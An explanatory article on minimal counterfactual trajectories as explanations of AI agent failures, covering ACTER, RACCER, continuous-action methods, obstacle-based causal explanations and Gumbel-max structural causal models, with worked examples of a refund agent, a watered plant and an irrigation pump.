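# Minimal counterfactual trajectories as explanations of agent failures

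## Explaining a failure by the smallest change that would have avoided it

A minimal counterfactual trajectory is a way of explaining why an AI agent failed at a task by describing a second run that differs as little as possible from the real one but in which the agent succeeds. An *agent* here is a system that takes a sequence of actions, each after seeing the results of earlier ones, such as a program that steers a simulated car or a language model that answers customers by looking things up and issuing payments. "Had the car moved to the right-hand lane a moment earlier, it would not have crashed" is an explanation of this kind. Researchers first developed such explanations for agents that learn by trial, error and reward (reinforcement learning), and later for agents built on language models.

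The explanation is for the *overseer*, the person who must judge the agent's behavior and decide whether to trust, correct or stop it. A single early decision can introduce the fatal error in a run of dozens or even hundreds of steps, and tracing it by hand is expensive and inconsistent, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). A common shortcut is to have a person or a language model read the finished record and name the mistake. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that such a label cannot separate a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They cite a catalog of 14 failure types, drawn from 150 runs, whose makers noticed that one type, poor verification, is also common in runs that succeed. Whether an agent's failure to check its work did any harm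 depends on what would have happened if it had checked.

### A wrong refund

Suppose an online shop uses a language-model agent to handle support tickets. One invented run goes like this:

1. The agent opens a ticket. A customer paid €80 for an order that came ten days late and asks for compensation.
2. It lists the shop's internal documents. There are two refund policies, dated 2025 and 2026, and a memo with the title "September notes".
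3. It opens the 2025 refund policy, which grants 20 percent of the price for a delay of more than a week.
4. It computes the amount: 20 percent of €80 is €16.
5. It refunds €16. The payment goes through, and the shop has no way to take it back.
6. It emails the customer to announce a refund of €16.

The agent skipped the memo, which announces that the 2026 refund policy is in force and that the rate has dropped to 10 percent. The customer should have received €8. Real runs are longer. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated retailer with similar traps, including outdated policies and unread memos, and their failed runs average 66 steps.

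The numbered list is the run's *trajectory*, the ordered record of its states or observations and its actions. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its next action, and is unrelated to the shop's refund policy. The rule may be partly random, so the same agent with the same ticket sometimes opens one file and sometimes the other. A *failure test* is the rule for deciding whether a run failed. Here a run passes if the customer has received exactly €8 and an email that names this sum. Somebody has to choose the test, and this run would have passed a laxer one that required only that the customer get an answer. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) makes the same point about cars, where an owner who cares about energy would count wasting fuel as a failure as well as crashing.

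Three changes might each have saved the run:

- At step 3, the agent opens the 2026 refund policy instead of the 2025 one.
- At step 4, it opens the memo instead of computing the amount.
- At step 5, it refunds €8 instead of €16.

Each candidate is an *intervention*. It replaces one element of the run and leaves everything before that point unchanged. The agent then continues by its own policy, and the resulting run is the *counterfactual trajectory*. After the change at step 3, the agent would probably read "10 percent", work out €8 and pay it. After the change at step 5, the agent might send another €8, because it still has its own calculation of €16 in view and sees that only €8 went out. No change at step 6 can help, since the money has gone. Among the counterfactual trajectories that pass the failure test, the *minimal* one is the closest to the actual run by some stated measure of distance.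 Counting replaced actions would not identify it here, because all three candidates replace exactly one.

Canale and Soulis write a run as τ = (a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ), where aₜ is the action at step t and oₜ is what the agent observed in return. The failure test, which they call a checker, gives the run a 1 or a 0, and an intervention (t, a′) replaces the action at step t with a′. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, define the counterfactual trajectory by keeping the run fixed up to step t, putting in the ideal action at that step and simulating the rest under the same policies. Their decisive failure step is the earliest one at which such a correction turns failure into success. In the refund run, the agent already acted sensibly at steps 1 and 2, so step 3 is decisive if correcting it makes the run succeed.

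In Canale and Soulis's example, a worker skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. They accept a repair at either step, not just the earliest, because operators care about whether the correction works. Someone who wants to know where the failure began will prefer Xia and colleagues' definition.

### Causes that make a difference

This reasoning is much older than AI. Courts in the English-speaking world ask whether the victim would have suffered the harm *but for* the defendant's act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this test appeals because it seems to isolate whether the act made a difference. David Hume gave a definition of cause in these terms in 1748, but philosophers made little of it for two centuries, largely because nobody had a clear account of what makes a claim about an unreal situation true. David Lewis supplied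 one in 1973. He compared possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been, by how closely they resemble the actual one. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes it, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true for a possible A when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but without C. Lewis also barred reasoning backward in time. For example, we can't infer that if the agent had opened the 2026 refund policy, the list of documents must have looked different a step earlier. The past stays as it was until just before the change, and the future unfolds from there, as it does when we intervene on a trajectory.

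But-for reasoning is known to fail when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds back only because the first fires and kills him. Had the first not fired, the second would have, so the but-for test clears the killer. Lewis handled this case by tracing a chain of dependence from one event to the next, here from the shot to the bullet in flight to the death. Agent runs can also contain backup causes. If the ticket had also carried a colleague's note with the old 20 percent rate, the agent might have paid €16 whichever document it opened, and the correction at step 3 would have changed nothing. It would be wrong to conclude that the outdated policy was harmless. A search for single changes can therefore miss a real cause, and a change that succeeds shows only that it would have been enough to avoid the failure.

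### From refused loans to runs of many steps

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) applied the idea of the closest possible world to automated decisions about people. In its example, a bank refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, but would have offered one at £45,000. The general form is that a model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned p′ if those variables had had other values and all others had stayed constant. Ideally the explanation changes the values as little as possible. It gives the applicant something to act on without requiring them to understand the model, whose internal state may consist of millions of variables.

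Wachter and colleagues thought several nearby counterfactuals would often help more than the single closest one, since the closest may depend on something the person cannot change. Courts have since moved some way toward counterfactual explanation. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. It held that the explanation owed to such a customer could appropriately include how far different personal data would have led to a different result, and that simply handing over the algorithm would not be enough.

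Holding all other variables constant causes no problem for a loan form, where income can rise while debts stay the same, but it makes no sense for a run of many steps. If an agent reads a different document at step 3, it has different figures at step 4, and holding step 5 constant would mean imagining an agent that calculates €8 but pays €16. Even if a later action stays the same, its circumstances have changed. *Personalized Path Recourse for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) raises this objection to methods that compare only which actions changed, since the whole path is already different after one different action.

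Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, imagine a physician whose patient has not improved over a course of treatment. The physician wants to know how a few different choices could have led to a better result. Their explanation is an alternative sequence that differs from the real one in at most k actions. They need a structural causal model to work out how this particular patient, rather than patients in general, would have responded. The model carries the chance events of the real case over into the imagined one.

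A further difficulty with sequences is that the agent may have had no way to reach the better situation. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate this in *ACTER* with a car that collides with another vehicle. Being in either the left-hand or the right-hand lane at that moment would have avoided the crash, so the two explanations look equally good if only the final moment is considered. But the steps leading up to the crash show that a third vehicle was occupying the left-hand lane, so the car could only have changed to the right. Their earlier survey, *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), gives an example from chess. When used to find a position in which a certain move would be best, an existing method produced a board that closely resembled the original but could not be reached from it by any sequence of legal moves.

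The car in another lane and the altered chessboard are *counterfactual states*. They answer the question "in which situation would things have gone differently?", or, in much of the early work on reinforcement learning, "in which situation would the agent have acted differently?" For an agent that plays Atari games, for instance, a method might generate a slightly altered screen on which the agent would have made another move. A counterfactual trajectory answers the question "what should the agent have done differently, starting from where it was?" *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws the line in the same place. Applied to the refund, the contrast is between two sentences:

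- Had the 2026 refund policy stood first in the list, the agent would have opened it.
- Had the agent opened the 2026 refund policy, the customer would have received €8.

The first is about how the agent chooses and could be true even if the refund would have come out wrong anyway. The second is about the outcome and doesn't explain why the agent chose as it did.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) gives two reasons for altering stretches of a run rather than single states. Altering a single state would miss plans that span several steps, and it might produce a state that no sequence of actions can reach. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost and colleagues (2022) avoided unreachable states by steering the agent into unfamiliar states through valid actions only, so everything they showed users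 could occur, at least in the training environment. Although their trajectories are also called counterfactual, they show how an agent behaves in informative situations, not how a failure could have been avoided.

### What an overseer may want from the explanation

Wachter and colleagues had in mind a person affected by a decision who wants to understand it, contest it, or get a better one next time. An agent's overseer has to deal with the same agent again, and so wants more from an explanation. An explanation can serve one of the following purposes well and be useless for another, so evidence that it "helps" tells us little unless we know which purpose it helps with.

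- Locating the error. In a run of 66 steps, knowing that the trouble started at step 5 saves most of the reading. Developers need this for debugging and auditors need it for their reports.
- Correcting it. A fix for this run need not be a fix for the agent. Paying €8 at step 5 would have settled the ticket and left the agent just as likely to open the wrong file tomorrow. Overseers may also want to know at what point a human should take over the controls, a use that Gajcin and Dusparic have in mind for expert users.
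- Predicting whether it will happen again. Psychologists distinguish "had your income been higher, you would have got the loan" from "if your income rises, you will get the next one", and Gajcin and Dusparic point out that for agents acting over time the two come apart. The bank may have moved its threshold by then. Some failures simply do not recur: when Canale and Soulis gave their agents two fresh attempts at each of 124 tasks they had failed, 78 of the failures met the standard for a systematic one, which was to fail at least two of the three tries.
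- Assigning responsibility. The law does not stop at the but-for test. It also asks whether the act was the "proximate" cause, as when a man stabs a woman who then dies because her religion leads her to refuse treatment. The refund raises a similar question. But for the colleague who left the 2025 file in the folder, or the one who gave an important memo a forgettable title, the customer would have received €8. A method that only ever replaces the agent's actions will never point to either of them.
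- Telling bad luck from poor skill or a wrong aim. The shop's system may list documents in random order, and the old policy happened to come first. Or the agent may never look at dates. Or its training may have rewarded happy customers, so that it prefers whichever policy pays them more. Gajcin and Dusparic propose counterfactuals about events and objectives for such cases, for example that a car would have slowed down if it had put safety above speed. In all three versions of the refund story, opening the 2026 policy at step 3 avoids the failure, yet the first calls for a tidier folder, the second for a more careful agent, and the third for an agent with different goals.

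## Defining and searching for the smallest change

Counting replaced actions could not rank the three corrections to the refund run. Finer measures of distance can, but they often give different rankings. These differences are easiest to examine when the overseer has a simulator and can rerun the end of a failed episode with other actions. Gajcin and Dusparic designed ACTER for this setting.

### What ACTER changes

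ACTER starts from a run that ended in failure. The user supplies the failure test, which Gajcin and Dusparic call a failure function. In their experiments, a run fails when a car hits another vehicle or when a tomato plant dies.

The search covers only the last k actions before the failure. Given the agent's actions A = [aₙ₋ₖ, …, aₙ₋₁], ACTER looks for another sequence of the same length, A* = [a*ₙ₋ₖ, …, a*ₙ₋₁], that does not end in failure. Gajcin and Dusparic set k to 5 for the car and to 10 for the plant. Gajcin (2025) suggests in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that the right k depends on the task. A few steps may be enough for a car crash, while explaining a medical system's choice of treatment may require going back months or years. The explanation cannot include a mistake made before the last k actions. If the car took the wrong exit ten steps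 before it crashed, ACTER can only show how it could have avoided the crash after taking that exit.

ACTER also prescribes the whole sequence. In the refund example, the agent followed its own policy after the correction. In ACTER, the simulator carries out all k actions of A*, including those that A* shares with A, even if the situation in which the agent originally took them no longer exists. A successful A* would therefore have avoided the crash, but this agent might not have followed it after a single correction. Gajcin's thesis addresses this problem in a related method, RACCER, which searches for reachable situations in which the agent would have acted differently. Unlike ACTER, RACCER scores each sequence on *fidelity*, the average probability that the agent's own policy would have chosen its actions. For example, a recovery brought about by a very risky treatment is a poor explanation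 of a cautious medical system, which would be unlikely to prescribe it.

### Five properties of a fix

ACTER judges a candidate A* by five properties:

- *Validity*, V(A*), is 1 if the run with A* passes the failure test and 0 if it does not.
- *Proximity*, P(A, A*), is the average size of the changes, (1/k) Σ |aᵢ − a*ᵢ|. Dividing each change by the largest possible one keeps the figure between 0 and 1.
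- *Sparsity*, S(A, A*), is the share of actions that differ: the number of positions with aᵢ ≠ a*ᵢ, divided by k.
- *Stochastic uncertainty*, Sₜ(A*), is the share of simulated reruns in which A* still avoids the failure when chance events turn out differently. The name is misleading, because a high value is good.
- *Recency*, R(A, A*), favors changes close to the failure.

Proximity requires a way to measure the distance between actions. In the highway task, "change lane" is no closer to "slow down" than to "speed up", so any replacement counts as a full change, and proximity and sparsity have the same value. Gajcin and Dusparic hope that learned representations of actions will allow a better measure. Language-model agents act by producing text, so they need a different measure, such as the number of changed tokens (word fragments).

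The definition of recency is unclear. The text of the ACTER preprint says recent changes are better, but the formula gives every position in the window equal weight, which would make recency a second count of changed actions. The reported results show that position must have affected the scores. Gajcin and Dusparic compared ACTER with five simpler methods that change exactly one action. With equal weights, all five would have the same recency score on the highway task, but their averages range from 0.09 to 0.31.

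Gajcin's thesis justifies preferring recent changes on the grounds that people tend to undo what happened most recently when they imagine how an event could have gone differently. RACCER-Rewind, the version of RACCER that searches the agent's past, measures recency by counting the actions from the first changed one to the end of the window. This formula cannot have produced ACTER's scores either, because some of them are below 0.2, the formula's minimum for a window of five even after dividing by the window's length. But it also favors recent changes and is easy to calculate by hand.

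### Two ways to save a tomato plant

Suppose an agent waters a tomato plant once a day for five days and can give it from 0 to 10 liters each time. Water beyond 4 liters a day harms the roots, and the points of harm equal the square of the excess, so 6 liters do 4 points of harm and 7 liters do 9. Half of all runs have damp weather, which adds 1 point to the run's total. The plant dies if the total exceeds 36 points.

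The agent gives 7 liters every day. The weather is dry, the harm adds up to 5 × 9 = 45 points, and the plant dies. One fix is to cut the last day's water from 7 liters to 4, which lowers the total harm to 4 × 9 = 36. Another is to give 6 liters instead of 7 on each of the last two days, which lowers it to 3 × 9 + 2 × 4 = 35. The plant survives in both cases.

| | One big cut | Two small cuts |
|---|---|---|
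| Liters per day | 7, 7, 7, 7, 4 | 7, 7, 7, 6, 6 |
| Validity (must be 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Proximity (lower is better) | (3/10) / 5 = 0.06 | (1/10 + 1/10) / 5 = 0.04 |
| Sparsity (lower is better) | 1/5 = 0.2 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Stochastic uncertainty (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Recency, by RACCER-Rewind's measure (lower is better) | 1/5 = 0.2 | 2/5 = 0.4 |

The two small cuts are the smaller change by proximity, since they save only 2 liters instead of 3, but the big cut is smaller by sparsity and recency. The big cut is also fragile, because in damp weather it leads to 37 points and a dead plant, whereas the two small cuts lead to 36 points and the plant lives.

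The choice affects what an overseer will conclude. An overseer who sees the large cut will wonder what went wrong on the last day, while one who sees the small cuts will suspect that the agent tends to water slightly too much. The second conclusion is closer to the truth, but even the small cuts leave three days of overwatering uncorrected, because the plant could survive without correcting them.

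One could add up the scores, after subtracting stochastic uncertainty from 1 so that lower is always better. With equal weights, the big cut gets 0.06 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.96 and the small cuts get 0.04 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.84, so the small cuts score better. If the stochastic uncertainty term gets half the weight, the big cut drops to 0.71 and scores better instead. The first version of RACCER used such a weighted sum. Gajcin lists two drawbacks: it was unclear how to choose the weights, since users and tasks differ, and the search returned only one answer per question.

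Tsirtsis and colleagues cap the number of changed actions and use dynamic programming to compute the best outcome within that cap. This avoids the need for weights, but someone has to choose the cap.

### Searching for a set of trade-offs

ACTER requires every fix to be valid and treats the other four properties as separate objectives. One fix *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, a third way to save the plant is a cut to 4 liters on the first day instead of the last. It matches the big cut on proximity, sparsity and stochastic uncertainty but has worse recency, 1.0 instead of 0.2. The big cut therefore dominates it, and nobody who accepts these four objectives has a reason to choose the first-day cut. Neither the big cut nor the pair of small cuts dominates the other. The fixes that no other fix dominates form the *Pareto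 front*, and an overseer can choose among them by preference. If a crash could have been avoided by slowing down or by changing lanes, a driver in a hurry may prefer the explanation about changing lanes.

Finding the front by trying everything soon becomes impossible. The car has five actions to choose from at each step, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences in a window of five, and each needs several reruns to estimate how often it works. With ten steps and eleven options (one to ten whole liters, or harvesting the plant), there are about 26 billion. ACTER therefore uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a population of candidate sequences and improves it over several generations:

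1. It makes the first population by adding random noise to the agent's actual sequence, so that the search begins close to what the agent did. The population has 50 sequences for the car and 100 for the plant.
2. It creates new sequences by selecting existing ones, combining parts of them and making random changes.
3. It pools the old and new sequences and sorts them into layers. The first layer contains those that no other sequence dominates, the second those that only the first layer dominates, and so on.
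4. It fills the next population from the best layer downward. If a layer only partly fits, the algorithm keeps the sequences whose scores least resemble those of their neighbors.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, for five generations with the car and ten with the plant.

The algorithm ends with a set of sequences because a sequence survives if no other dominates it, even if it does well on one objective and badly on the other three. The preference for uncrowded regions in step 4 keeps the survivors spread out. A weighted sum would push the whole population toward a single sequence.

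The set may not contain the smallest possible change, because the algorithm doesn't try every sequence. For the car, it examines about 300 of 3,125. Gajcin adds that the population size and the window need careful tuning for each task, and that evaluating the candidates can take a lot of computation. The method also needs a simulator, not just logs of past runs, because it reruns each candidate to estimate stochastic uncertainty.

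### How well ACTER does

Gajcin and Dusparic trained one agent for each task and collected its failures, which were 247 crashes in 1,000 driving episodes and 62 dead plants in 2,000 farming episodes. ACTER found a fix for 89 percent of the crashes and all of the dead plants. It produced an average of 2.36 alternatives per crash and 2.04 per dead plant. The farming alternatives were much alike, since the plant had often died because the agent failed to harvest it in time, and the remedy was to harvest sooner.

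Each of the five simpler methods picks one step as important and tries random replacements there. One picks the step where the agent was least certain what to do, and another picks the step where it was most certain. A third, HIGHLIGHTS, picks the step with the widest gap in expected reward between the best and worst actions. On the highway, the least-certain rule did best of the five, finding fixes for 53 percent of crashes, and the most-certain rule did worst, with 15 percent. On the farm, the most-certain rule did best, finding fixes for 90 percent of the dead plants, and the least-certain rule did worst, finding none. Gajcin and Dusparic infer that the driving agent crashed where it was uncertain, while the farming agent was confident in its mistakes. An overseer who checked only the least-certain steps would have found the problem on the highway but missed it completely on the farm.

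ACTER's fixes were larger than those of its rivals. On average they changed 1.5 of the 5 actions on the highway and about 4 of the 10 on the farm, while the other methods always changed one. This is partly by design, because ACTER's averages include every fix in each set, and some fixes change more actions to be safer. Its highway fixes avoided the crash in 85 percent of simulated reruns, against 61 to 76 percent for the others. The preprint also says ACTER had the best score for stochastic uncertainty on the farm, but it reports 0.0 for ACTER and for every rival that found any fix, so only the highway result shows an advantage for ACTER.

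None of the five competing methods tries all the possible one-action changes, although a crash has only 20 of them, four other actions at each of five positions, and a computer could test them all. The gap between 53 and 89 percent therefore reflects both searching more positions and being allowed to change more than one action, and it is unknown how many crashes needed a second change. In ACTER's user study, participants who saw its fixes were no better at diagnosing new crashes than those who saw only which action was to blame.

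### When the action is an amount

For an agent that doses insulin or throttles an engine, the question is usually by how much an action should have differed. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) introduces the problem to general readers with these two cases. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* measures the distance between the actual amounts aᵢ and the alternative ones a′ᵢ in relative terms:

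D = Σ |aᵢ − a′ᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + δ)

The small constant δ prevents division by zero. Raising a dose from 0.03 to 0.06 units of insulin counts as a change of about 1, while raising one from 1.00 to 1.03 units counts as a change of only about 0.03, although both add 0.03 units. This suits settings where proportions matter more than absolute quantities. It works less well when the agent gave no insulin, because changing the dose from zero to a′ᵢ counts as a change of a′ᵢ/δ, which depends mainly on a constant that has no medical meaning.

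The method counts any run that starts from the same state and earns a higher total reward as an improvement, with no separate test for failure. In the worked example, a controller gives a patient with type 1 diabetes a dose of insulin every three minutes for an hour and earns rewards for keeping blood glucose in the target range. The actual run earned 12.8. The best of three alternatives earned 13.7 at a distance of 1.13, which, spread evenly over 20 doses, would be a change of a little under 6 percent per dose. That alternative also follows a rule a doctor might set, to inject 0.03 units whenever glucose is below 100 mg/dL.

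"Any improvement" is a weak condition when the change is an amount, such as a dose. If the reward responds smoothly to the dose, half the change may bring half the improvement, which still meets the condition, and so may a quarter or less. The search then has no smallest change to find, or only a vanishingly small one that explains nothing. A failure test with a threshold, such as whether glucose stays above 70 mg/dL, would avoid this problem.

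In practice, the method avoids the difficulty by maximizing G(τ′) − λD, the reward of the new run minus its distance from the old one, weighted by a λ that the user sets. A larger change then scores higher than a smaller one if its extra reward exceeds λ times the extra distance. As λ increases, the method will tend to move from the best treatment toward the one nearest to what the patient received.

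The search uses TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns policies giving one definite amount in each state, to train a new controller on the combined score. The penalty for distance is applied at the end of each run. The trained controller can produce alternatives for a whole set of runs, such as a patient's recent history. The overseer sees how this second controller would have acted from the same starting point, which explains the first controller even less directly.

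In a simulated moon landing, this approach found a better run for 81 percent of the test runs, while letting the original controller try again, with no search for counterfactuals, found one for 61 percent. With training and testing across three levels of gravity, the approach found better runs in 82 percent of cases and retrying did so in 50 percent. Retrying alone therefore produced a good part of the improvement. Adding a strict rule could eliminate the method's advantage. When the lander had to switch its engines off whenever its sideways speed was low, the method found better runs in only 31 percent of cases in the first setting and 42 percent in the second, fewer than retrying. The test sets were small, with 12 landings and 18 stretches of insulin treatment, though each result averages seven trials. The evaluation used only the simulators' reward functions, and no physician or patient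 assessed the dosage plans.

### Changing the road instead of the driver

In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) change the agent's surroundings rather than its actions. Their agent is a simulated car driven by a neural network on a track full of obstacles, and they ask which obstacles caused a crash. A *sufficient explanation* is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track. A *necessary explanation* is a set whose removal from the full track changes the outcome. Each set must be minimal, meaning that it would no longer have this effect if any obstacle were dropped from it.

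In one of their scenes, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it, because obstacle 1 still leads to the same crash, but removing both 1 and 3 does. Each is a backup for the other, like the two assassins in the philosophers' example. A developer needs a sufficient explanation to reproduce the crash for debugging, and a necessary one to prevent it.

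"Minimal" means something different here than in ACTER. A necessary explanation is minimal if no part of it would change the outcome alone. The same crash can have two minimal explanations, one with two obstacles and one with five. The definition of success is also loose. The outcome counts as changed when the car no longer fails *in the same way*, and the simulator registers a crash into a different obstacle as a different failure. A car that misses obstacle 6 but hits obstacle 4 therefore counts as a success.

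With 19 obstacles, there are more than half a million sets that could be removed. An exhaustive search can test them in order of size and stop at the first whose removal changes the outcome. The faster algorithm of Yaacov and colleagues begins with 50 random removals and notes which of them changed the outcome. It gives each obstacle a *degree of responsibility*, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest outcome-changing set that contains it. An obstacle whose removal is enough by itself scores 1, and one that must be removed together with one other scores ½. The algorithm then removes obstacles in order of responsibility until the outcome changes, and puts back any it didn't need to remove. It needed fewer simulation runs than exhaustive search in every setting, but the savings varied widely. It took 171 runs instead of 386 on one short, wide track with 19 obstacles, and 324 instead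 of 340 on a curved road in a more demanding simulator.

Knowing which obstacles matter also helps to find a nearby scene in which the car gets through, because the search can move only those. Yaacov and colleagues compared this approach with two others, giving each 400 simulation runs per crash. One was DeCaF, an earlier method that learns a model of the system's behavior from simulated successes and failures, then uses it to look for a success close to the original failure. The other was random search, which moves obstacles at random and keeps the successful scene closest to the original. They did not let any method move the obstacle that the car had hit, since that would have been a trivial solution.

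In the simpler of the two simulators, both the new approach and random search avoided the original crash every time. DeCaF sometimes failed, and on one winding track with 17 obstacles it succeeded in 85 percent of cases. In the harder simulator, MetaDrive, no method succeeded everywhere, but the new approach had the highest success rate in every setting. The methods differed more clearly in how far they moved the obstacles. The table gives average distances for some of the scenes with 19 obstacles, where a lower value means a smaller change.

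| Track | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winding, short and narrow | 0.42 | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| Segmented, long and narrow | 0.32 | 0.45 | 1.40 |
| MetaDrive, straight | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| MetaDrive, curve | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

The new approach came closest in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles. These averages cover only the crashes that all three methods managed to avoid, which keeps the comparison fair but leaves out the hardest cases. The advantage over DeCaF also depends on the number of simulation runs allowed, and at the lowest number the two were about equal. Success rates alone are a poor guide, because random search never failed in the simpler simulator but moved the obstacles two or three times as far as necessary.

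Such an explanation shows an overseer which features of the road the driver could not handle in combination. It does not suggest a better action, and it is of little use to anyone who cannot move the obstacles. But it can identify causes outside the agent, such as the outdated file in the refund example.

### Pairs of runs that expose a reward function

Sometimes the overseer suspects the agent's goal rather than any one action. The agent may have learned its reward function, the rule that scores its behavior, incorrectly from human examples or feedback. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, by Wehner and colleagues, shows the overseer part of a run next to an altered version, with the reward the learned function gives each. If the only change is that the agent ignores an injured person, and the reward is higher, something is wrong with the function. The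 method uses no failure test, and a pair is good if it teaches the overseer something about the rewards.

Wehner and colleagues tested this with a second model in place of human viewers. They trained it on the pairs and measured how well it predicted the rewards of runs it had not seen. Its predictions improved but remained far from perfect. A model can process many more pairs than a person would be willing to view, so the result shows that the pairs contain information about the reward function, but not whether a human overseer could extract it.

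## When chance affected the outcome

Rerunning a correction with new chance events, as ACTER does for its stochastic uncertainty score, can mislead readers about a single case. The one big cut in the tomato plant's water scored only 0.5 because it fails in damp weather. But the weather in the actual run was dry, so the cut would certainly have saved this plant. The score is useful for deciding whether to use the correction again, but it is the wrong figure for explaining why this plant died.

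The same mistake is easy to make with systems that learn to simulate an environment. Two simulated runs with different actions may both look realistic but differ in hidden background conditions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that comparing such runs does not isolate the effect of the action.

### A pump that wore out

Suppose an agent runs a farm's irrigation pump for three days and chooses between fast and slow each morning. A sound pump delivers 3,000 liters a day at fast speed and 2,000 at slow speed. A worn pump stalls at fast speed and delivers nothing, but still manages 1,000 liters at slow speed. After a fast day, a sound pump is worn the next morning with a probability of 50 percent, and after a slow day with a probability of 30 percent. A worn pump stays worn. The farm needs 5,000 liters in total, and this run delivers only 4,000:

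| Day | Pump in the morning | Speed | Liters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sound | fast | 3,000 |
| 2 | worn | fast | 0 |
| 3 | worn | slow | 1,000 |

This description of the pump is a *Markov decision process*. It has states (sound, worn), actions (fast, slow), rewards (the water), and transition probabilities. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that this action leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. The outcome of a run is the sum of its rewards over T steps.

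The transition probabilities give a 70 percent chance that the pump would have stayed sound if the agent had run it slowly on day 1, but that figure is for sound pumps in general. This pump wore out after a single fast day, so something about the pump or the day may have made wear likely at any speed.

A *structural causal model* makes room for that something. It gives the next state as a function of the current state, the action and a noise term: Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ). The noise Uₜ stands for everything else that affects the result, such as the heat or a flaw in a bearing. Once its value is fixed, the next state follows with certainty. Answering the question then takes three steps, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

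1. Infer the noise from what happened, keeping only the values that would have produced the actual result.
2. Change the action.
3. Recompute the result with the same noise.

The first step is easy for the tomato plant. The total harm was 45 points, and damp weather would have made it 46, so the weather was dry. With less water on the last day and the same dry weather, the total would have been 36 and the plant would have lived.

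The pump's noise is harder to recover. Suppose each day has a hidden stress level from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and a pump in good condition wears out above 50 at fast speed and above 70 at slow speed. These thresholds reproduce the probabilities of 50 and 30 percent. The pump wore out at fast speed, so the stress on day 1 was between 50 and 100. Slow running would have saved it if the stress was between 50 and 70, which is two fifths of that range. The probability that slow running would have saved this pump is therefore 40 percent. Fresh reruns give 70 percent because they include days with stress below 50.

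### More than two possible results

A single scale of stress works because the pump has only two conditions. With more than two, the conditions must be put in some order along the scale, and the order affects the answer. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four outcomes, whose probabilities are 25, 25, 30 and 20 percent. They lay the outcomes end to end on a line and draw a random point, which lands on outcome 2. Another action would have made the probabilities 0, 25, 25 and 50 percent. The same point would then land on outcome 3 if the outcomes were in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but on outcome 4 if the order were 1, 2, 4, 3. Both orders fit the transition probabilities equally well, so no data can show which is right.

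Outcome 3 is a strange answer, though. The other action makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 exactly as likely as before, so why would the result have switched from 2 to 3? Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call *counterfactual stability*. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i under the actual action and p′ᵢ its probability under the alternative. If outcome i occurred, the counterfactual outcome cannot be j when

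p′ᵢ / pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ / pⱼ.

The result can switch to another outcome only if the alternative action multiplies that outcome's probability by a larger factor than it multiplies the actual outcome's probability. In the example, the factor is 1 for outcome 2, 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so the result could switch to outcome 4 but not to outcome 3.

The *Gumbel-max* model satisfies this condition for any number of outcomes. It gives each possible next state a score, and the state with the highest score comes next:

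Sₜ₊₁ = argmaxₛ [log P(s | Sₜ, Aₜ) + Uₜ,ₛ]

Each Uₜ,ₛ is drawn independently from the standard Gumbel distribution and can be computed as −log(−log u), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this distribution, each state is selected with exactly its transition probability. To infer the noise, one can draw many sets of random numbers and discard those that would have selected a state other than the actual one. The remaining sets, combined with the probabilities for the new action, give the counterfactual results. The model is stable because the random numbers stay the same, so another state can replace the actual one only if its log probability has increased by more than the actual state's.

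For the pump, Gumbel-max gives the same 40 percent as the scale of stress. Oberst and Sontag prove that with two actions and two outcomes, stability implies an older assumption from epidemiology, that the action with the better odds never turns a good result into a bad one. Here, this means that a pump that would have survived a fast day would also have survived a slow one.

### The best run with at most k changes

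Tsirtsis and colleagues build their search on this model. They first replace the ordinary transition probabilities at each step with counterfactual ones, P_τ, estimated from 1,000 samples of the noise that fits the actual run τ. They then search for the best result that changing at most k actions could have achieved. Because the options at each step depend on how many changes are left as well as on the current state s, they plan over pairs (s, l), where l counts the changes so far.

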